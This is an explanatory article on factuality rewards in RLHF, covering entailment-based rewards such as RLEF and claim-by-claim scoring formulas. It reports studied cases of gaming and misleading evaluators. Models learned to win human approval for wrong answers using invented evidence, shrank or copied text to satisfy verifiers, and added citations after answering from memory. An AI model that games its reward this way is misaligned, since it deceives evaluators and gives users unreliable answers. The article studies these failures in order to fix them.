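# Factuality rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback: entailment-based rewards and the penalty for unsupported claims

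## Why training on human preferences does not by itself make answers true

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. In its first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns from a vast body of writing which tokens tend to follow which. The pretrained model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

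Models trained with RLHF still state falsehoods confidently, an error researchers call hallucination. One proposed remedy is a factuality reward, which favors statements that evidence supports, or answers that match a known correct one, and penalizes answers that are wrong or unsupported.

### The usual pipeline

The standard recipe for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model at the time, to imitate them.

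Next came the comparisons. For each prompt, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the numbers until the gap between two answers predicts which one people chose:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

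Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (PPO in InstructGPT, often GRPO in newer work) makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a model that pursues its score too far drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a charge for drift, the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two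 probability distributions lie:

reward in training = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. With natural logarithms, an answer that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of about 2.3β. The penalty limits drift from the reference model, whether or not the answers are true. If the reference model was already likely to state some falsehood, repeating it incurs no penalty.

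### What the preference reward measures

Neither formula contains a term for truth. Truth affects the reward only to the extent that raters notice errors and mind them, and that the reward model learns this pattern from their ratings. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

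Raters who care about truth often cannot check it. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point to limited attention, payment per item and the influence of a confident tone as reasons. They also cite an experiment in which people judging machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

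Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when a model trains against judgements of this kind. They had Llama-2-7B, a small open model, answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choices. The reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which option was right. After RLHF, they approved the model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. Some of the new arguments cherry-picked or invented their evidence. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens, so the time limit probably made the effect larger, but commercial raters also work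 under time pressure.

Length is the best-documented feature that raters reward in place of accuracy. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web and found that longer answers tended to win, though less strongly when the user wanted a simple fact. Answers with more citations also tended to win. The team checked a sample of citations against the cited pages. In the model of user preference, citations that supported the statement had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant ones had 0.273. These are correlations, but they suggest that many users prefer answers with more citations without checking whether the citations support the claims.

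Reward models inherit such preferences and can exaggerate them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as padding, jargon or vagueness, and compared which answers people and preference models chose. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and the reward models did so more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The vagueness result matters for factuality because a broad statement is harder to prove false than a specific one. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, found that they detect deliberately planted errors fairly well but have more trouble with the errors that language models make unprompted, which are the ones that training needs to remove.

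Developers still have to work around the length problem. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, keeps an RLHF stage with a learned reward model. It adds a length penalty to that stage because answers had grown longer in the earlier stages without becoming correspondingly more useful.

Some evidence points the other way. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, users preferred long answers less strongly than Search Arena users did, and clearly favoured citations that supported the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked answers down when the inline citations did not match the reference list, although longer answers still won more often. InstructGPT made up information about half as often as the original GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains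 everything the answer needs and a rater can compare the two on the same screen. Preference training seems to improve accuracy where checking is easy, and the problem is with questions that require the rater to look something up.

### What happened to biographies

Requests for biographies are questions of that kind. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues examined how each stage of ordinary training affected the factual accuracy of the model's biographies. They first fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a large open model, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then trained it with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning loop. They measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits a biography into small statements and gives the share that Wikipedia supports.

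| | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore on biographies | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| Correct facts per biography | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| Wrong facts per biography | 26.8 | 35.0 |

On a general test of instruction following, an automatic judge preferred the newly trained model to its predecessor in 72.9% of comparisons. The new model's biographies were longer and contained more correct facts, but about eight of the roughly twelve claims that training added to each biography were wrong.

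Results on two other sets of factual questions were mixed. The score rose from 38.6 to 41.6 on one and fell from 54.4 to 52.9 on the other. The experiment was not strictly RLHF, because the preferences came from the model judging its own answers and the training used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta did train with RLHF, scored even lower on biographies, at 33.2, but it differs in too many other ways for a clean comparison. When Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ordinary preference training again lowered the biography score, from 53.9 to 51.6.

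Training a model to prefer more accurate answers can make its own answers less accurate. Lin and colleagues found this in a pilot study with Llama-2 7B. They let one copy of the model look things up, which made its biographies much more accurate, then used those biographies as the preferred examples and the unaided model's as the rejected ones. FActScore fell from 35.7 to 23.5. They attribute the drop to facts in the preferred examples that the model did not know, which taught it to assert things it had no knowledge of. When they instead sampled several biographies from the unaided model and used FActScore to pick the better and the worse, the score rose from 37.9 to 41.6. The gain came from grading the model's own attempts, as a factuality reward does.

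### Why guessing pays

Grading answers against a key instead of using raters removes the raters' preference for long answers, but it can reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem by comparison with school exams. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing, a student who has no idea should still write something. Similarly, a model with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from "I don't know", so training that raises the score will favour the guess. It will also favour stating the guess flatly, since a hedge earns nothing extra.

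Kalai and colleagues write mainly about benchmarks, the public tests on which developers compete, and most of the ones they examined grade in this way. They have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The same arithmetic applies to any reward based only on whether the final answer is right. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports much higher hallucination rates in models after large-scale reinforcement learning, or after training on long worked reasoning. It suggests that rewards of this type may be the cause, though its evidence for this is indirect. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, so that guessing improves the expected score only above a stated level of confidence.

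### Three ways for an answer to fail

So far "wrong" has meant several different things, which an example helps to separate. A museum leaflet lists opening hours of ten to five, Tuesday to Sunday, and free entry for children under twelve. A parent gives the leaflet to a chatbot and asks about a Saturday visit with an eight-year-old.

If the chatbot replies that the museum opens at nine, it contradicts the leaflet. If it adds that there is a café on the ground floor, that claim is unsupported because the leaflet doesn't mention a café, though there may well be one. Suppose the leaflet is two years old and the museum has since started closing at four. The reply "it is open until five" then agrees with the leaflet but is false. Researchers often use "faithfulness" for agreement with a supplied text and "factuality" for agreement with the world, and benchmarks such as *HalluScore* (2026) label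 the two separately.

In logic and linguistics, the relation between leaflet and answer is called entailment. A text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis) when the statement must be true if the text is. For example, "open Tuesday to Sunday" entails "open on Saturday". Natural language inference (NLI) models judge this relation, typically sorting pairs into entailment, contradiction and neither. Miroyan and colleagues used much the same three categories when they had a language model check whether citations supported the statements attached to them.

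A claim is a single checkable statement extracted from a response. "You can come on Saturday, your daughter gets in free, and there is a café" contains three claims. The verifier judges claims during training. It can be an NLI model, a language model with retrieved documents, or a simple match against a known answer. Given the leaflet, a good verifier would pass the first two claims and mark the café as unsupported. It could not detect the outdated closing time, because it can only check claims against the evidence it has.

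The chatbot could also have abstained by saying that it did not know whether there was a café. HalluScore counts "I don't know" as an error but not as a hallucination, because the model has presented nothing as fact. It is harder to decide how a reward should treat abstention, since a model that always abstains never says anything false but is of no use to the parent.

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. If the museum chatbot earned a point for every supported claim, it could reply that the museum is open on Tuesday, that it is open on Wednesday, and so on through the week. Every claim would earn a point, but the parent would have to search through them for the answer. Preference rewards can also be hacked, as happened with the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

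### A verifier in the same loop

A verifier changes only where the score comes from. The model still writes answers to prompts, the algorithm still makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, and developers can keep the KL penalty.

Some systems replace the learned preference reward with the verifier's score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a reward that combines the share of claims that are supported, the amount of supported detail, and relevance to the question. Other systems add the two rewards together. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model on factual rewards and the score of an ordinary preference model. During training, the preference score rose from 0.1 to 0.8, and the reward for recalling facts rose from about 0.4 to 0.75. These figures show that one model can improve on both at once, but they are weak evidence of better answers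 because the model was trained to raise those same scores.

The FLAME experiments give a reason for keeping a preference signal. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on factual comparisons alone, its biography score reached 47.1, but it won only 40.8% of helpfulness comparisons against a model with ordinary preference training. A model trained on both factual and preference comparisons won 51.7% and had a biography score of 44.9. The literature on RLHF still covers factuality rewards because mixed systems take part of their reward from people's comparisons, and systems that rely entirely on a verifier still use the RLHF training loop.

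## Using an entailment model as the reward

News summarisation is a convenient task for a factuality reward because the article contains all the evidence needed to check the summary. The verifier only has to judge whether the article entails the summary. Researchers were training summarisers on such judgements by 2018. The most fully documented case is reinforcement learning from entailment feedback (RLEF), which a team at Google Research and Bar-Ilan University published in 2023.

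### Early entailment rewards

The first entailment rewards corrected an older kind of reward, which counted the words that a generated text shared with a human-written one. Such counts miss errors that involve a single word. For example, "a man is playing football" shares most of its words with "a man is playing basketball". In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) therefore subtracted a fixed amount from the word-overlap score whenever an entailment model gave the caption an entailment probability below 0.33. Human raters compared the resulting captions with those from a model rewarded for word overlap alone. They saw no difference in relevance in 70% of cases, preferred the corrected version in 18.4% and the other in 11.6%.

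The survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022) credits Li and colleagues (2018) with bringing entailment into abstractive summarisation, in which the model writes new sentences instead of selecting some from the article. According to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), they used the entailment score of the generated summary as the reward. Others did not change the training and instead used entailment scores to choose the best of several finished summaries.

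Also in 2018, Pasunuru and Bansal's *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* used the average entailment probability of a summary's sentences as a reward. Very short sentences scored misleadingly well, so the paper multiplied the average by the summary's length relative to a human-written reference summary. It also used the reference summary as the premise. Using the full article worked less well, most likely because entailment models had been trained on much shorter premises. The average entailment score rose only from 27.2% to 29.0%.

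Entailment-based verifiers of the time correlated weakly with human judgements. The 2022 survey lists two, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.25 on one set of news summaries and 0.07 and 0.04 on another, XSum. Entailment scorers still became standard components. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, included one among the ready-made rewards in their open software library.

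### How RLEF computes the reward

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses the article as the premise and the generated summary as the hypothesis, so training needs no reference summaries. An existing entailment model with 11 billion parameters scores each pair. It outputs "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis and "0" if it doesn't, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "1".

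An entailment model is designed for complete sentences, so it can't usefully score half a summary. The model being trained therefore receives the entailment reward on its last token, the marker that ends the summary, and zero on every token before that. The learning algorithm has to estimate which words affected the reward.

Roit and colleagues started from a summariser that had already learned from human-written summaries, and kept a copy of it as the reference model. For a whole summary, the combined reward is:

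reward = (1 − α) · log P(entailed) + α · log[π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here x is the article and y is the summary. The first term favours summaries that the verifier accepts. On its own, it would also favour a sentence copied from the article or a summary with almost no content. The second term is the KL penalty, which preserves the summariser's previously learned ability to pick out the main point and write a readable sentence.

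The setting α splits the weight between the entailment reward and the KL penalty. Dividing the whole formula by (1 − α) gives an equivalent KL penalty of strength β = α/(1 − α). The team focused on two versions, with α = 0.1 (β of about 0.11) and α = 0.2 (β = 0.25).

Suppose a rewrite raises the entailment probability from 0.1 to 0.9. With α = 0.1, the first term rises by about 2. For a 20-token summary, the KL penalty cancels that gain only if the model has made each token, on average, 2.7 times as likely as before. With α = 0.2, a factor of about 1.6 is enough. The two versions also differed in temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, so α doesn't explain all the differences between their results.

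### What the logarithm does

| Entailment probability | Reward (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 |

The entailment reward has a maximum of zero, so it works only as a penalty. The penalty is small when the verifier gives the summary a fairly high probability of being entailed, and it grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. A clearly unsupported summary, with a probability of 0.001, receives a penalty ten times as large as a doubtful one at 0.5.

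One advantage is that the model can learn even from very bad summaries. Raising the verifier's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 points to the reward, whereas a pass mark of 0.5 would treat both as failures. The disadvantage is that the reward depends heavily on small differences at the bottom of the scale, where the verifier's probabilities may mean little. The step from 0.001 to 0.01 adds almost four times as much reward as the step from 0.5 to 0.9.

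The logarithm also favours caution. A model whose summaries all score 0.5 has an average reward of −0.69. If half its summaries score 0.99 and half score 0.01, the average probability is the same but the average reward is −2.31. A model can avoid the large penalties by leaving out details that might be unsupported.

### Results on news summaries

The main test used XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles. Its makers took the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier research had found that the remaining text entailed only about 20% of these sentences. A model trained to imitate these summaries therefore learns to add details that aren't in the source.

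Roit and colleagues compared RLEF with ordinary supervised training and with supervised training on only the 60% of examples that their verifier accepted. For the human evaluation, they used 100 articles and had three raters judge each summary.

| | Supervised | Supervised, filtered | RLEF, α = 0.2 | RLEF, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI score: verifier accepts (%) | 63.9 | 74.5 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
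| Attribution: raters find it fully supported (%) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Raters find the main idea (%) | 61.6 | 61.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Raters find it concise (%) | 35.0 | 34.3 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| ROUGE-1: word overlap with reference | 45.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length (tokens) | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

With α = 0.1, RLEF doubled the share of summaries that raters found fully supported, a gain of 29 points. The margins of error are about six points either way. They were calculated as if three ratings of the same summary were independent, so the true margins are somewhat wider, but the gain is still much larger.

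Filtering the training data with the same verifier was much less effective than RLEF. One likely reason is that RLEF grades the model's own attempts, an approach that also worked better than imitation in the biography experiments by Lin and colleagues.

The lower ROUGE score is harder to interpret. Raters found only 23.6% of the reference summaries fully supported, so a model that stops inventing details should share fewer words with them. The raters also thought the shorter summaries captured the main idea more often. The model did not resort to copying long passages either, since a measure roughly equal to the average length of copied runs rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

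The team also compared RLEF with a summariser that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts, the NLI score was 99.4 for RLEF, 94.6 for the preference-trained model and 94.1 for the team's own supervised model. The preference-trained model wrote the longest summaries, at 37.1 tokens compared with 26.6 for RLEF. To test transfer, the team used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. RLEF again scored highest, at 95.0, but the supervised model scored 92.5 and the preference-trained model 91.5.

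These comparisons are weaker evidence than the XSum results because they involved no human raters, the models differed in size, and RLEF was trained to raise the score used to compare them. Q², a separate measure, checks a summary by generating questions and comparing the answers. RLEF's Q² score was higher than the preference-trained model's by about three points on TL;DR and by less than one on the news articles.

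More recent experiments support the finding that preference training adds little factual accuracy here. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) compared supervised and preference-trained versions of three models on TL;DR. Preference training lowered all three models' results on AlignScore, another consistency measure. The drop ranged from 1.2 points for a Llama model to 11.8 for BART, an older and smaller model.

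### Why human raters accepted fewer summaries

The verifier accepted 94.7% of the α = 0.1 summaries, and the raters accepted 56.6%. For the supervised model, which had never trained against the verifier, the figures were 63.9% and 27.3%. Training against the verifier raised both rates by about 30 points and left the gap between them roughly the same, so the gap doesn't show that the model learned to fool the verifier.

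Part of the gap comes from the instructions, which required raters to answer "no" if a summary departed from the article even slightly. All three raters gave the same answer on only 60% of the summaries, so a stricter or more lenient group might have produced quite different totals.

The verifier also missed real errors. Most raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, and Roit and colleagues examined the offending phrases. In 28 cases the summary added a small detail such as a name, number, place or job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, so the detail was not invented, but the article didn't support it.

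RLEF can't remove errors that its verifier doesn't detect, and the verifier had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied partly on memorised facts instead of on the article alone.

### What changed in the text

To see how the summaries improved, the team compared summaries of 200 articles from successive stages of training with α = 0.2. They examined 60 cases in which the verifier's verdict changed from one stage to the next, usually from rejection to acceptance. The model had dropped a detail in 27 of these cases, replaced something specific with a broader phrase in 13, changed the main claim in 16, and replaced one detail with another in 8. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

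For example, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" in one version had "returned to Earth" in the next. In another case, two people arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" were described in a later version only as arrested. The main event and the people involved usually stayed the same.

Much of the improvement therefore came from the summaries claiming less. That is appropriate for a one-sentence news summary, and the raters' conciseness scores support this. But such a summary may omit a detail the reader needs, and none of the human ratings measured how much useful information the summaries had lost.

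### Why small models collapsed

In a separate experiment, Roit and colleagues trained models of 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters with the same settings. The verifier accepted more summaries from all three after training. The two larger models kept their summaries close to the original length, but the smallest model's summaries shrank to half the length of the references. This is reward hacking, since a summary with fewer details has fewer claims for the verifier to reject.

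The team offers two possible explanations. A larger model may be better at satisfying the verifier and the KL penalty at once. Its reference model is also larger and may give a lower probability to uninformative summaries, which would make the KL penalty a better safeguard against them. However, one small model in the main results, with 220 million parameters, did not collapse. Its summaries averaged 17.7 tokens, and its NLI score rose from 52.4 to 79.9.

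Ye and colleagues had similar difficulties when they used metric scores directly as rewards in early trials. Their models often lost abilities they already had, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Avoiding it required both a large model and a large metric. They do not report figures for these trials.

They instead turned the scores into preferences. The model wrote two very similar summaries of each article, and the team scored both with an entailment-based metric and a text-similarity metric. They kept the pair only if both metrics scored the same summary higher, then trained the model on the remaining pairs with DPO. They saw no catastrophic forgetting, even in the 406-million-parameter BART. Its AlignScore on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while a three-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 2.6 points from a much higher starting score.

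This method also favoured leaving information out. When ChatGPT compared the method's summaries with those from ordinary supervised training, it preferred the supervised ones in seven of eight settings. Its explanations cited the greater detail in the summaries it preferred.

### Entailment rewards for answers based on documents

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 is on question answering rather than summarization. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. Some models choose their own searches. Developers can often also reward the model for matching a known correct answer, but rewarding only the final answer can make the model's use of evidence worse.

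Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, tested a model that searches medical sources, lists numbered evidence for its claims and then answers an exam question. After supervised training, 16.5% of its claims either had no citation or cited something that did not support them. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers raised accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but also raised the share of such claims to 31.8%. The model had learned to answer largely from memory and add citations afterwards. *GRACE* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. Rewarding only the task score lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's faithfulness to its context from 67.7 to 63.6, and adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps improved both faithfulness and the task score.

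A common remedy is to add the two rewards together. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) takes a weighted sum of answer accuracy and the faithfulness of the reasoning to the retrieved text. Chen and colleagues went further and made the reward for a correct answer conditional on the evidence. An entailment model checks each claim against the passages that the claim cites, and every claim must score above 0.7. Leaving out two smaller terms that concern the searches, the reward is:

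reward = (1 if the answer is correct and every claim passes, otherwise 0) + 0.5 · F

F is the average entailment probability if every claim passes, and −0.5 if any claim fails. A correct answer whose claims all pass with an average of 0.9 earns 1.45. If one claim fails, the reward falls to −0.25, less than the 0.45 for a wrong answer whose claims all pass with the same average. RLEF also scores the text as a whole, but its verifier gives one overall probability, so it can't identify which claim failed.

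With this reward, the share of uncited or unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. When Chen and colleagues removed the condition but still added F, the share was 12.8%. Without the condition, a correct answer with a failed claim received a reward of 0.75, so the model could still gain reward by guessing from memory. Chen and colleagues scored these results with a different language model, whose scores agreed well with those of physicians.

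The team also replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text. Accuracy dropped by 17 points for the model trained with the full reward and by 5 for the one trained on answers alone. This suggests that the first model relied more on its evidence, although an entailment check can't prove that the evidence led to any particular answer.

Other systems change what the verifier examines or how it gives its verdict:

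- *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a consistency model to each sentence of the reasoning. When a sentence fails, the system cuts the text there and has the model continue from the faithful part.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) asks a language model whether the context supports the answer, "regardless of whether it seems right or wrong", and uses the probability of "YES" in the reward.
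- *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) uses an entailment score to guide a search among possible answers. It charges heavily for contradictions and weights claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts separately. RLEF's verifier has only two outcomes, so it puts both kinds of error in one class.

Longer answers also make copying a more attractive shortcut. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. It can be written as:

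R = s_own + ρ · (s_copied − s_own)

Here ρ is the share of sentences that the model copied, and the two s terms are the shares of its own sentences and of its copied sentences that pass the check. Copied sentences almost always pass. On one set of questions, Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences failed 3.7 times as often as its copied ones. The model can therefore raise R by copying more, without making its own sentences more reliable.

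Training with GRPO and no KL penalty had this effect. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the copied share of the text grew from 38.8% to 72.8%. Answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the score for containing the expected answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the model declined to answer more than twice as often and wrote shorter answers. When the researchers penalised copying directly, the model declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

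RLEF produced little copying on XSum. Its reference model had learned to compress an entire article into one new sentence, which may have made the trained model less likely to raise the reward by copying.

Pham and colleagues' solution is to give credit sentence by sentence. A sentence earns nothing if the model copied it, or if it only restates what the question already implies. For the others, the credit depends on p, the probability that the passages support the sentence:

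credit = 1 − ln(p)/ln(0.5) if p is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

A sentence with an entailment score of 0.9 receives a reward of 0.85. A score of 0.4 or 0.001 receives zero, whereas RLEF's logarithm would penalize 0.001 far more than 0.4. This lower limit prevents one very bad sentence from dominating the reward. Training then compares each sentence's reward with the average for all sentences in the model's sampled answers to that question, so sentences with zero reward become less likely whenever others receive some.

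The team tested the method on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the error rate among sentences the models wrote themselves fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators checked one of the models and found that its share of unsupported sentences had fallen from 33.2% to 24.8%. However, the method does not reward declining to answer, and the trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer.

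## Scoring long answers claim by claim

RLEF could judge a news summary with one verdict because a sentence of about 20 tokens can contain only a few errors. A biography may contain thirty claims. If each has an independent 95% chance of being supported, all thirty will be supported only 21% of the time. A pass-or-fail verdict would also give a biography with one wrong date the same score as one that is wrong throughout.

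In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on questions that need answers several paragraphs long. About 90% of the model's claims were correct, but only 38% of its answers were free of errors.

Scoring each claim separately gives partial credit for a mostly correct answer. It also suits questions that come without a document, because the verifier can search for evidence on each claim.

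### From an answer to a score

Suppose an answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York contains the sentence "It opened in 1736 as an almshouse and stands on First Avenue." A claim-based verifier works in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims and words each one so that it makes sense alone: Bellevue Hospital opened in 1736, Bellevue Hospital began as an almshouse, Bellevue Hospital stands on First Avenue.
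2. A search engine or document index retrieves passages that may bear on each claim.
3. An NLI model or a language model judges whether the passages support the claim.
4. A formula combines the verdicts. If the passages support two of the three claims, the simplest score is 2/3, which is the factual precision.

Researchers built the best-known versions of this pipeline to evaluate models, and only later used them for training. FActScore, from 2023, checks biographies against Wikipedia. Amatya and colleagues note that its extraction method doesn't carry over to other subjects. SAFE, from 2024, covers more topics. It also adds steps to rewrite claims that contain vague references such as "it" and to discard claims that are irrelevant to the question.

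VeriScore, also from 2024, found that the relevance check removed many claims worth verifying, so it drops the check. It extracts only claims that evidence could settle, which excludes opinions and advice. It uses the neighbouring sentences as context during extraction, so it needs no separate rewriting step. It then checks the claims against web search results.

Every step adds noise. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extraction twice on the same answers, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims. The choice of evidence matters even more. They also rechecked biography claims that web searches had supported, and found that passages from the person's Wikipedia article supported about two fifths of them. A true claim can therefore count as supported under one system and unsupported under another.

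### Scores as training pairs

Human checking is too slow to supply this score during training. Professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one biography of a well-known person, and early automatic pipelines also took minutes. Developers therefore first used claim scores offline, scoring a fixed set of answers before training began.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) called their version FactTune in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They sampled ten short biographies of each of 288 people from a small Llama model and scored them with FActScore. In every pair of biographies of the same person, they marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, without any human ratings.

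On biographies of other people, Llama-2 7B's correct claims per answer rose from 13.5 to 19.3, and its incorrect claims fell from 6.5 to 2.8. The gain was smaller when training started from Llama-2-Chat, which had already had RLHF. Incorrect claims fell from 6.3 to 4.4, but correct claims also fell, from 21.4 to 20.0. Both the training pairs and the final counts came from FActScore, so some of the improvement may be specific to that measure. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model was more fluent than the ordinary supervised model in only 33% of comparisons.

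Tian and colleagues also tried a score that needs no documents. They turned each claim into a question, such as when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and sampled 20 answers from the model. If 70% of the answers are "1955" and 30% are "1953", the estimated chance that a randomly chosen answer is correct is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. Choosing biographies with this score led to a smaller improvement, with Llama-2 7B making 3.7 incorrect claims and 12.7 correct ones per answer.

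FLAME used preference pairs in a similar way. Both methods are limited because the pairs come from the model as it was before training. As the model changes, it may start making errors that none of the pairs contain. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new answers throughout training, but it needs a fast verifier and gives the model many more opportunities to exploit the reward formula.

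### When one more claim pays

The formula in the last step determines whether adding a claim raises the expected reward. Let T be the number of claims in an answer and F the number that the verifier marks as supported. Suppose the model could add one more claim, which the verifier would mark as supported with probability p.

A common reward is F/(T + 1), in which the extra 1 prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims. Adding the claim changes the expected reward from F/(T + 1) to (F + p)/(T + 2). Multiplying out shows that this is an increase only if

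p > F/(T + 1)

An answer with 20 supported claims out of 29 receives a reward of 20/30, or 0.667. Adding a supported claim raises the reward to 21/31, or 0.677, while adding an unsupported one lowers it to 20/31, or 0.645. The loss is twice the gain, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being supported.

Other formulas set very different requirements for the same answer:

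| Reward | Score for 20 of 29 | Chance of support the next claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share supported, F/T | 0.69 | above 0.69 |
| F/(T + 1) | 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| F1 with K = 30 | 0.68 | above 0.34 |
| F − λ(T − F), with λ = 1 | 11 | above 0.50 |
| F − λ(T − F), with λ = 2 | 2 | above 0.67 |
| 1 if every claim passes, otherwise 0 | 0 | no chance is high enough |

Let F be the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. If the reward is F/T or F/(T + 1), how likely a new claim must be to raise the expected reward depends on the rest of the answer. If only 2 of 9 claims about an obscure person are supported, another claim raises the expected F/(T + 1) if it has more than a 20% chance of being supported. If all 29 claims about a famous person are supported, a new claim needs a chance above about 97%. Less likely guesses can therefore raise the reward where the model is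 already doing badly.

Subtracting a fixed penalty λ for each unsupported claim makes the effect of an extra claim independent of the rest of the answer. If the claim has probability p of being supported, it adds p − λ(1 − p) to the reward on average, which is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ).

F1 is the usual summary score in SAFE and VeriScore. It combines precision, F/T, with a form of recall, F/K, capped at 1. Here F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and K is the number of supported claims the evaluator expects from a good answer. Below the cap, F1 equals 2F/(T + K), and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of support exceeds half the current score. This threshold is never above 50%, so F1 encourages long answers with many doubtful claims until the answer has K supported ones. After that, an extra claim must meet the same requirement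 as under F/T.

Under an all-or-nothing reward, by contrast, adding a claim can't raise an answer's chance of passing the verifier, because it gives the answer one more way to fail. A claim that is certain to pass leaves the expected reward unchanged, and any other claim lowers it. The model therefore has no incentive to pad its answer, or even to write more than one sentence.

These thresholds only indicate the direction in which a reward will shift a model's answers, because the model doesn't calculate them. It generates many answers, and training reinforces the ones that score better.

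### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

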